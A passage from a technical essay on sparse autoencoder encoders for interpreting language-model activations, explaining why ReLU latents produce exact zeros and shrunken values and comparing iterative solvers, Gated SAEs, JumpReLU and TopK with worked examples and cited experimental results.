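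Goroshin and LeCun describe a ReLU with an encoder bias as a positive-only version of the shrink function, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any number smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. Konda and colleagues trace the problem to the unit's two roles, selecting which directions to use in the reconstruction and measuring how much of each to use. A negative bias helps with the selection but distorts the measurement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same conflict to motivate JumpReLU, whose separate threshold can set weak activations to zero without lowering strong ones. With ReLU, setting the neighbouring latents to zero when feature 1 has strength 2 would take a bias of −0.62, but latent 1 would then also be zero whenever feature 1's strength was below 0.62.

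## Why the training objective favours exact zeros, and how closely one layer can match it

The threshold lets a ReLU latent output exactly zero, and the training objective usually favours codes with many zeros, even when we set the encoder aside. If the dictionary is fixed and we can choose any non-negative values for all m latents on a single input, the code with the lowest loss usually contains many exact zeros. The ReLU encoder computes a rough version of this code in one step.

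### The best code for a fixed dictionary

Let y = x − b_dec be the input measured from the baseline, and let D be the matrix W_dec, whose columns are the unit-length dictionary directions d_1 to d_m. We want the non-negative code z that minimises

½‖y − Dz‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The ½ simplifies the formulas and only rescales λ. Statisticians call squared error plus an L1 penalty the lasso, so this objective is the non-negative lasso.

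Let r = y − Dz be the residual, the part of the input that the code has not rebuilt. Raising z_i by a tiny amount ε lowers the error term by about ε(d_i · r) and raises the penalty by ελ. At the best code, no such change can lower the total, which gives two conditions:

- If z_i > 0, then d_i · r = λ.
- If z_i = 0, then d_i · r ≤ λ.

An active latent can move up or down, so at the optimum a small increase must reduce the reconstruction error by exactly as much as it raises the sparsity penalty. An inactive latent can only move up, so the only requirement is that increasing it doesn't lower the objective. The objective is convex, so every local minimum is global, and any code that meets these conditions for every latent is optimal.

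Because the condition is an inequality, a latent is exactly zero for every input where its direction's correlation with the residual is at most λ. The condition depends on the residual rather than the input, so a direction can match the input well and still get a zero when other latents have already accounted for the match.

### Why a squared penalty adds no zeros

Suppose we replace the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) one, ½λ(z_1² + … + z_m²). Raising z_i by a small ε now increases the penalty by about ελz_i, so the increase is negligible when z_i is zero. Slightly activating any latent whose direction correlates positively with the residual, however weakly, then lowers the loss.

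The difference is easiest to see when the dictionary directions are at right angles, because each latent's best value then depends only on its own dot product u = d_i · y. If negative values are allowed, the squared penalty gives u/(1 + λ). The non-negative lasso gives max(u − λ, 0). Here are the results for λ = 0.5.

| Penalty and allowed signs | u = 3.1 | u = 0.4 | u = −0.4 | u = −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
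| None, either sign | 3.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| None, non-negative | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, either sign | 2.07 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −1.33 |
| Squared, non-negative | 2.07 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, either sign | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| L1, non-negative | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact zeros in a ReLU code have two separate causes. The L1 penalty sets small values of either sign to zero, and the non-negativity constraint sets every negative value to zero. The squared penalty shrinks every value by a third but sets none of them to zero.

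### Zeros from non-negativity alone

When directions overlap, requiring non-negative values can zero a latent even though its direction points partly the same way as the input. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input y = (1, −0.2), and no penalty. The weights 1.15 and −0.25 reconstruct y exactly, but if weights must be non-negative, the problem becomes non-negative least squares and the best weights are 1 and 0. The residual is then (0, −0.2). Its dot product with the second direction is −0.16, so raising the second weight would increase the error.

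The vectors that non-negative weights can build form a cone, which in this example is the wedge between the two directions. The input lies outside the wedge, and the nearest point in the wedge is on an edge, where only one direction has a nonzero weight.

The same argument limits the number of active latents in n dimensions. If y lies outside the cone, the residual is nonzero, and the conditions above (with λ = 0) require every active direction to be perpendicular to it. Barring coincidences, at most n − 1 directions can be perpendicular to the same vector, so at most n − 1 latents are active. With 16,384 latents and 4,096 dimensions, at least 12,289 latents are therefore zero, but up to 4,095 can still be active, which is far too many for a readable code.

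Inside the cone there is no such guarantee. Some dictionaries positively span the space, which means that non-negative weights can build any vector at all, so no input lies outside the cone. The pentagon of five feature directions from the previous section is one of them. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, each of these codes rebuilds the vector perfectly:

- (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a sum of 1
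- (0, 1.618, 0, 0, 1.618), with a sum of 3.24
- (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sum of 3.5

The last code is the correct one with 0.5 added to every entry. The five directions sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry never changes the reconstruction. All three codes are non-negative and have zero error, so only the L1 penalty favours the correct one. No code with zero error can have a sum below 1, because a unit of weight adds at most 1 along direction 1, and only latent 1 adds that much. A very weak squared penalty would instead give about (0.84, 0.26, 0, 0, 0.26), since spreading the weight over three latents lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.84.

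Wide dictionaries probably resemble the pentagon in this respect. In 4,096 dimensions, 16,384 random directions would almost certainly surround the origin and so positively span the space. Trained directions are not random, but with four times as many latents as dimensions, non-negativity alone probably does little to determine the code.

### The encoder as one step of a solver

In general, no simple formula gives the lasso's solution. A standard way to compute it, called proximal gradient descent, repeats two operations with a step size μ:

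u = z + μDᵀ(y − Dz)

new z = max(u − μλ, 0)

The first line changes each latent in proportion to its direction's correlation with the current residual. The second line applies the positive-only shrink function from the previous section, usually called soft thresholding. It returns the non-negative vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² plus μλ times the sum of v's entries. A function of this kind is called a proximal operator.

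*AbsTopK* derives the SAE encoder by starting this procedure from z = 0 with a step size of 1 and stopping after one round. At the start the residual is the whole of y, so the result is

z = max(Dᵀ(x − b_dec) − λ, 0)

This is the ReLU encoder with the dictionary directions as its weight rows and every bias set to −λ. An SAE learns both the rows and the biases, so b_enc takes the place of −λ.

Other sparsity penalties and constraints lead to other encoders in the same way. If each non-zero latent adds a fixed penalty λ, dropping a reading u adds u²/2 to the error, so keeping it lowers the total loss only when u exceeds √(2λ), which is the rule JumpReLU applies. A hard limit of k non-zero values gives TopK, and *AbsTopK* derives a signed activation function by dropping the non-negativity constraint.

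One round is enough when the directions are at right angles, because switching on one latent then leaves the others' correlations with the residual unchanged. When directions overlap, as the two above do, one round can give the wrong code. For y = (1, −0.2), the second direction's dot product with y is 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44, so the one-step encoder with no bias outputs (1, 0.44), with a squared error of 0.37. The best non-negative code is (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04.

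The 0.44 comes entirely from the part of the input that the first latent already reconstructs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general fault. When two directions overlap, activating one should reduce the evidence for the other, but a one-pass encoder computes all its activations in parallel, so it cannot make that correction.

Repeating the step does make it. With a step size of ½ and no penalty, the two latents develop as follows.

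| Round | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0 |

Latent 1 continues towards 1, and latent 2 stays at exactly zero.

A trained encoder can also do better than this one-step formula, because its rows need not equal the dictionary directions. For example, the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give readings of 1.15 and −0.25, which ReLU turns into (1.15, 0). The support is now correct, although the first value is 0.15 too high. These rows are 127 degrees apart, while the dictionary directions are 53 degrees apart. Bricken and colleagues observed the same tendency towards wider separation in trained SAEs.

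These two rows form the inverse of D, which exists only because there are as many latents as dimensions. An SAE has many more latents than dimensions, so no matrix can undo its decoder.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE uses amortised inference, which means it trains one encoder for all inputs instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each. The resulting loss in code quality is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-layer encoder cannot avoid this gap entirely.

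Their theorem concerns N features in an M-dimensional space, where M < N and at most K features are active at once, with K ≥ 2. It assumes that M is at least K log(N/K) and that the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so that different sparse codes give clearly different vectors. According to compressed sensing theory, a suitable solver can recover the codes under conditions of this kind, but by their theorem, a single linear map followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU cannot recover them all.

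The earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows the problem. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, ReLU removes the two false readings of −0.5 and gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. But the vector still determines the correct code, because (1, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code with at most two active latents that produces it.

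O'Neill and colleagues prove that no other choice of encoder rows would fix this. Let w_ij be the reading that feature j, at strength 1, produces on latent i. For latent 1 to be right when feature 1 is active alone, w_11 must be 1. For it to be right when features 1 and 2 are active together, w_11 + w_12 must also be 1, so w_12 must be 0. The same holds for every pair, so the table of readings must be the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But every reading is computed from the same M numbers, so the table's rank is at most M, which is less than N. They leave biases out of the proof but note that the result extends to encoders that have them. A latent that has to be right at every strength needs a bias of zero.

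The theorem is about an encoder that must be exactly right on every sparse code, so it doesn't show how large the errors are or how often they occur on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues stress this limit when they compare the theorem with earlier results, which show that a ReLU autoencoder whose weights start near the true dictionary can find the right support with high probability on random codes. The rank argument also applies only to a single pass, so it doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

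Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) give one of these more favourable results in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*. They assume the true values are independent, non-negative, bounded and usually zero. A one-pass ReLU encoder then approximately recovers them with high probability if its rows have length 1, its bias is set from the averages of the data and the codes, and the directions barely overlap. Recovery improves as the true codes become sparser.

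For a rough estimate of the errors, suppose 50 features are active at strength 1, out of 16,384 with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Their combined interference on an inactive latent has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. A threshold of four standard deviations, 0.44, allows only about one false activation for every two inputs, but the encoder then misses most features weaker than 0.44. A solver that first subtracts the contribution of the strong features could still find many of these.

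Barin-Pacela and colleagues use theoretical scaling laws to make a related comparison. With a million features and 100 active at a time, nonlinear sparse recovery needs roughly 920 dimensions, while purely linear recovery needs roughly 20,000. A 4,096-dimensional activation vector falls between the two. These figures leave out constant factors, and a ReLU encoder is not purely linear, so they only suggest how much an encoder might lose by treating each latent separately.

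### What richer encoders gain

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with known features. Most of their experiments used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They paired each true feature with a latent and averaged the correlations, so a perfect code scores 1. They compared the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises the code separately for every input.

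When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each code individually from the SAE's starting point did best.

In the realistic case, where the dictionary also had to be learned, the MLP recovered the codes only slightly better than the SAE. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Both the MLP and sparse coding learned dictionaries that were about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's.

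Sparse coding's lead may be partly because O'Neill and colleagues allowed its codes to be negative, which a ReLU's outputs cannot be. They drew the feature strengths from a standard normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent that tracks the positive half of such a feature perfectly and outputs zero otherwise has a correlation of only about 0.73 with it. The comparison between the SAE and the MLP is fairer in this respect if both end in a ReLU.

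They then trained three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768-entry activation vectors, using 16,896 latents and 406 million tokens of web text.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average L0 | Latents that never fired | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
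| Iterative solver | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

To score interpretability, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used that explanation to predict which text examples would activate the latent. The MLP encoder did better on error, sparsity and interpretability, although twice as many of its latents never fired. This is evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder would find less natural features. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a model's activations result from many rounds of computation, so there is little reason to limit the encoder to one. However, the experiment covered only one layer of a small model, the explanations used only each latent's strongest activations, and O'Neill and colleagues could not explain why the MLP's latents scored so much higher.

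The iterative solver's result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had not tuned the solver for this scale. It ran 100 gradient-based steps per batch and never produced an exact zero, so they computed its L0 by counting values below 0.00001 as zero. The lasso's solution contains exact zeros, but a method that only approaches that solution by small gradient steps can stop just short of them, whereas soft thresholding produces them directly.

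### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

If the one-pass encoder were the main problem, keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing the encoder with a proper solver should help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this with FISTA, a faster version of the repeated gradient-and-threshold procedure above. Their artificial features had strengths between 0 and 1, so none were negative. They also left some combinations of features out of the training data to test whether the codes stayed accurate on them.

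With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, so the problem was solvable. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA hardly helped. The correlation with the true features was about 0.15 to 0.4, whether the codes came from the SAE's encoder, from FISTA started at zero or from FISTA started at the encoder's output. A dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates reached about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The researchers conclude that the dictionary limits the SAE more than the encoder does. Even the best code describes the wrong features if the dictionary's directions are wrong.

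Earlier results from O'Neill and colleagues suggested the same thing. In their experiments, optimising each code individually did best with the true dictionary but brought almost no benefit with one that an SAE had learned.

More data did not fix the SAEs' dictionaries. In a problem with 100 features, the alternating method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples. With 5,000 features, however, neither the alternating method nor the SAEs found directions close to the true ones.

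I have some reservations about the headline conclusion. TopK was a partial exception in another experiment with 100 features, where it learned a good dictionary and scored about 0.87 on new combinations with its own encoder. The appendices also attribute more of the problem to the encoder than the main text does. One reports that replacing the encoder with FISTA consistently improved on the plain SAEs, especially on new combinations, and another describes the encoder as the bottleneck.

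The ReLU SAEs were also barely sparse. With 5,000 features, ten of them truly active, they activated about 120 latents, and in another summary of the results they activated about 90% of all latents. Their training penalty was 0.0001, while FISTA's was 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the solver's penalty widely, but the SAE dictionaries still performed poorly. This doesn't show what dictionary a ReLU SAE would have learned under a stronger training penalty.

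Encoder errors also make the dictionary worse during training, because an SAE learns its dictionary from the codes that its encoder produces. When the encoder activates the wrong latents, their directions get the wrong updates, and replacing the encoder after training does not correct them. This would explain why the MLP encoders of O'Neill and colleagues led to better dictionaries, and why a dictionary learned from FISTA's codes did so much better than an SAE's.

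On real language models, the benefit of better inference has been small so far. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the FISTA-based method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These tests didn't withhold any combinations of concepts, so they don't cover the case where the experiments on artificial data found the largest differences.

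Each FISTA round multiplies by both the dictionary and its transpose, which takes about twice as much computation as an encoder pass. The 200 rounds used on Gemma therefore take about 400 times as much as a single encoder pass.

### Which concept shapes each encoder can detect

A ReLU latent fires on a half-space, but a latent in the non-negative lasso can fire on a narrower region. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the one-step encoder activates latent 2 on every input within 90 degrees of its direction. The best unpenalised code activates it only if the input's second entry is also positive. This narrows the region to a 143-degree wedge, which excludes the input (1, −0.2). A ReLU encoder can move or tilt a latent's one flat boundary, but it cannot add another.

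Hindupur and colleagues treat this as a general property of SAEs. In their formulation, training searches for the best dictionary and sparse codes, but only among codes that the chosen encoder can produce. Each encoder therefore works best for concepts with a particular geometry:

- ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a plane can separate from the rest, and the number of active latents can vary from input to input.
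- TopK latents compete for k places, so whether one fires depends on the others' readings. The resulting regions are unions of pyramids, which suit concepts that differ in angle. But every input gets the same number of active latents, whether its concept is simple or complex.

They tested the first point on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. For each latent, they computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires on all of a cluster's points and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK scored similarly on both clusters, and not especially well on either.

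A second experiment used five clusters in 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions. TopK could not adjust the number of latents to the cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. For the 6-dimensional cluster, k had to be 8.

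Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both cases. It computes the input's distance from a learned point for each latent, then finds the nearest non-negative code whose entries sum to 1. This second step works like soft thresholding with a threshold that depends on the input, so it still produces exact zeros. SpaDE had latents with perfect F1 scores for both clusters in the plane. On activations from the image model DINOv2, it also had such latents for four of ten image classes.

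These tests suit SpaDE because their concepts are mutually exclusive. Each point belongs to one cluster and each image to one class, so measuring the distance to a typical example works well. Under the superposition hypothesis, features add, with dozens active on the same token, and their sum may lie far from the typical example of any one of them. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general. Their experiments show that a ReLU SAE can miss a concept because of its shape, even when it is plainly present in the data.

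## Why active latents come out too small, and the activation functions that correct it

An SAE can activate the right latents but give them the wrong values. With an L1 penalty, the wrong values are usually too small, an error called shrinkage or feature suppression. Shrinkage comes from the penalty, not from ReLU itself, but most of the activation functions that have replaced plain ReLU were designed at least partly to remove it.

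### Shrinkage for a single feature

Suppose a feature lies along one dictionary direction in a space of d dimensions and has strength g whenever it is present. Let a be the value of its latent. Many implementations average the squared error over the d entries, so on an input with this feature the loss is

loss = (g − a)²/d + c·a

where c is the penalty coefficient. Raising a slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 2(g − a)/d and raises the second at a rate of c. The two balance at

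a = g − cd/2

If g is below cd/2, the best value is 0. The feature's frequency does not appear in the formula, because inputs without the feature add nothing to the loss when the latent is off.

With c = 0.002 and d = 512, the latent loses 0.512 whatever the strength of the feature.

| True strength | Best latent value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 10% |
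| 20 | 19.488 | 2.6% |

This is soft thresholding again, where the subtraction that removes weak values also lowers the strong ones. Only the first effect helps sparsity, since a latent at 4.488 counts towards L0 as much as one at 5.

The shrinkage per latent changes when active directions overlap. If two latents are active and their directions have cosine similarity ρ, each shrinks by (cd/2)/(1 + ρ). With the same c and d, that is 0.34 for ρ = 0.5 and 1.02 for ρ = −0.5. When ρ is positive, each latent makes up part of the other's shortfall. When ρ is negative, each cancels part of the other's contribution, so lowering both reduces the penalty while adding less reconstruction error.

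### How much shrinkage there is in practice

Statisticians have long known that the lasso shrinks its estimates. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) credits Wright and Sharkey (2024) with raising awareness of this problem in SAEs. The clearest early measurements used one ReLU SAE for each of Pythia-70M's six layers, with 2,048 latents per SAE and the values of c and d used above. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last.

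These ratios overstate shrinkage somewhat. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect SAE produces shorter outputs even when its values are unbiased. In that case

E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²

so an SAE that misses a fifth of the squared length of its inputs gives outputs about 89% as long with no shrinkage at all. They therefore use a different measure,

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

Multiplying every reconstruction by 1/γ minimizes the reconstruction error. If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would help, and if it is 0.9, all the outputs should be about 11% larger. The ReLU SAEs trained on GELU-1L, a one-layer model, had γ below 1, and it fell further as the penalty increased. So the bias is real, although we can't determine its exact size on Pythia-70M from the length ratios.

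We can also judge the damage by removing the penalty after training and then training further with the encoder frozen. The set of active latents cannot change, but a scale factor for each latent can correct its values. On Pythia-70M this had the following effects, averaged over the layers, where the perplexity gap is how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the true activation.

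| Further training | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty kept | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and b_dec | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, dictionary and b_dec | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The dictionary directions hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between the old and new directions. The encoder could not be trained as well, because without the penalty many more latents started to fire.

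Closing a quarter of the perplexity gap is a good result for a correction that doesn't change which latents are active. But more than 90% of the squared error remained, so most of these SAEs' error came from something other than the size of the active values.

The single-feature formula also predicts that every latent needs the same absolute correction, regardless of how strong or frequent its feature is. In layer 5, the increase in a latent's average value had almost no correlation with the logarithm of its strength (−0.08), as predicted. Contrary to the formula, the increase had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of frequency, meaning that latents that fired often had been suppressed more. The formula considers each feature alone, so it ignores overlap between latents that are active together. It is unknown whether this overlap explains the frequency effect.

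### Two other reasons for low values

Besides the L1 penalty, interference from other features can make a latent's value too low. An encoder estimates a feature's strength from a reading that includes this interference. Suppose the true strength has a variance of 1 and the interference adds noise with a variance of 0.25. The multiplier that gives the smallest squared error is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, because a larger one would let more of the noise into the reconstruction. Statisticians call this regression dilution. Unlike L1 shrinkage, it multiplies the value by a factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and it remains when c is zero. A scale factor after the encoder can't remove it, because it would amplify the noise along with the signal.

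Features can also cancel in the input itself. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs that have no penalty, no biases, and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. In one example with three features in two dimensions, the first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest, but its latent has less than half the value of the first, so ranking latents by value to explain this input would put the wrong one at the top.

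Cui and colleagues call this "feature shrinking" too, but no change to the penalty or the activation function would recover the missing 0.8, because the vector contains only the difference between the two features. They show that the problem disappears when features are extremely sparse, because two features then almost never occur together.

### Correcting the values while keeping the support

Gao and colleagues devised a test that separates errors in the latents' values from other faults. They run the encoder on an input and record which latents are active. Keeping the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed, they then search for the non-negative values that give the smallest squared error. If an SAE's values are biased low, the new values should be higher on average than the encoder's.

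Refinement increased the activations in the ReLU SAEs. In the TopK SAEs, which train without an L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and not consistently upward or downward. Refinement noticeably improved reconstruction and next-token prediction for both designs, but it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of latents or from the dictionary itself.

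Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial model that compresses 32 sparse features into eight dimensions. The model drops ten of the features and represents the other 22. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with 128 latents, about four of which were active per input.

| SAE | L0 | Reduction in squared error after refinement | Average change in active values |
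|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The last column is strong evidence that the L1 penalty had biased the values. The 91.2% is harder to carry over to language models, because four adjustable values can fit a vector with eight entries quite well, but 50 values have much less freedom to fit one with 4,096. If the percentages are applied to the average errors Bal reports for the two designs, the refined L1 SAE has a lower error than the refined TopK SAE, about 0.0013 against 0.0037. Gao and colleagues found nothing like this on real activations.

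In the toy model, refinement corrects the activation values but leaves the dictionary directions unchanged, so it does not fix the L1 SAEs' failure to recover some features. Bal counted a represented feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. At this sparsity, the TopK SAEs recovered all 22 features in every run, while the L1 SAEs recovered 77% on average.

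Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on GELU-1L. They froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from their own design, the Gated SAE. They concluded that an SAE trained with L1 also learns worse encoder and decoder directions.

### The conflict between false positives and shrinkage

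Even without an L1 penalty, a ReLU latent would have trouble producing accurate values, because its bias has to suppress interference. Suppose a feature is present on one input in a thousand, at strength 1, and the interference on the other inputs is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Different biases then give these results.

| Encoder bias | False activations per true one | Value when the feature is present |
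|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 159 | 0.9 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 0.8 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

A rarer feature needs a more negative bias, because there are more chances for a false activation between its true occurrences. Making the latent reliable here reduces its value by 40%. Larger encoder weights can restore the value at one feature strength but leave it wrong at others, as the pentagon example showed.

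A threshold of 0.4 with no bias would give the same small number of false activations and leave the value at 1. Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and TopK all, in some form, determine whether a latent is active separately from how large it is. They differ mainly in how they set and train the cut-off.

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent. With y = x − b_dec, they are

gate = W_gate y + b_gate

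magnitude = W_mag y + b_mag

The latent's value is ReLU(magnitude) if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. Only the sign of the gate affects the output, so the training penalty can lower the gate without directly lowering the values of active latents.

A second full encoder matrix would increase the SAE's parameter count by about half. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, which adds only two numbers per latent. The two conditions then reduce to a single threshold on the magnitude, so the encoder is equivalent to JumpReLU. Training the two matrices separately gave slightly worse performance.

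The gate is difficult to train because it is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The loss therefore has three parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first part of the loss is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values, which do have a useful gradient. The third is the error of x̂_gate, the reconstruction of the input from those same gate values through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without the third part, the penalty could close every gate.

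The gate values still shrink, but the reconstruction doesn't use them. The frozen copy also keeps the dictionary from adapting to the shrunken values. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary task train the decoder too, performance fell, which supports their view that the L1 penalty should affect as few parameters as possible.

They tested the design on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to match. In practice, total training time increases by much less than 50%, because producing the language model's activations takes much of the time. Even against these larger ReLU SAEs, the Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions at the same L0 at nearly every site, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same quality. The Gated SAEs' γ was close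 to 1.

The gain in interpretability was less clear. In a blind comparison of 342 latents, raters gave each one a score of 2 for interpretable, 1 for possibly interpretable or 0 for not interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the later conference version, adds that all the raters were the paper's authors or their colleagues, and concludes only that the two kinds of latent are similarly interpretable.

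The comparison may also be slightly unfair to ReLU. ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that simple pruning might close some of the gap. An experiment in their appendix gives this some support. They replaced each SAE's encoder with a stronger solver for choosing latents from the trained dictionary, and the best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was then comparable to the best Gated one. ReLU SAEs trained with a weak penalty may therefore learn good dictionaries but have encoders that activate too many latents.

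### JumpReLU and the gradient of a jump

In JumpReLU, each latent has its own positive threshold θ, where its value jumps from 0 to θ instead of rising gradually from zero. This makes it possible to penalise the number of active latents directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is L0 for one input. A latent costs λ when it is active, whether its value is 0.5 or 50, so shrinking it brings no reward. Making the values smaller and the decoder columns longer brings none either.

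A tiny change to θ usually leaves the code for a given input exactly as it was, so θ has no gradient in the ordinary sense. The average over all inputs behaves differently. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs whose pre-activation was just above it, which increases the average error and lowers the average count. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

(average extra error from dropping the latent at θ − λ) × p(θ)

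Here p(θ) is the probability density of pre-activations at the threshold. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, dropping a value of θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the two effects balance at θ = √λ. The earlier derivation gave √(2λ) because it used half the squared error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this rate from a batch by counting the inputs whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around θ and dividing by the width of the window. They do this with a straight-through estimator, which gives the optimiser an artificial derivative in place of the true one. Their window is 0.001 wide, on activations scaled to a mean square of 1. If p(θ) were 0.5, only about two inputs in a batch of 4,096 would fall in the window. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, while a wider one biases it by including inputs that a small change in θ would not affect.

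The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights, dictionary and biases are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, so the penalty cannot shrink the active values.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU damaged the language model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. JumpReLU also takes little compute, since it only compares each latent with its own threshold and its loss has no auxiliary term. It requires choosing the window width and the starting value of θ.

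JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These high-frequency latents make up less than 0.06% of the total, or at most about 79 of 131,072. But 79 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens would supply about eight active latents per token, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100. High-frequency latents also tend to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think a modified loss could suppress them, though they say this might eliminate JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs. Part of that lead may depend on these latents.

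The activation function is older than this training method. Konda and colleagues used it in 2014 under the name TRec, and in early 2024 Glen Taggart applied nearly the same function, which he called ProLU, to language-model SAEs. Taggart also used an artificial gradient for the threshold but kept an L1 penalty. ProLU did worse than both TopK and Gated SAEs in Gao and colleagues' tests, while JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK in the JumpReLU paper's tests, so the training method appears to matter as much as the formula for the output.

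### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so it can be trained on squared error alone, without the penalty or the artificial gradient. Because k sets the L0 directly, there is no λ to tune. Gao and colleagues' version also has no encoder bias, because the cut-off adapts to each input. The gradient of the error reaches only the k selected latents, so latents that are never selected stop learning and need separate remedies.

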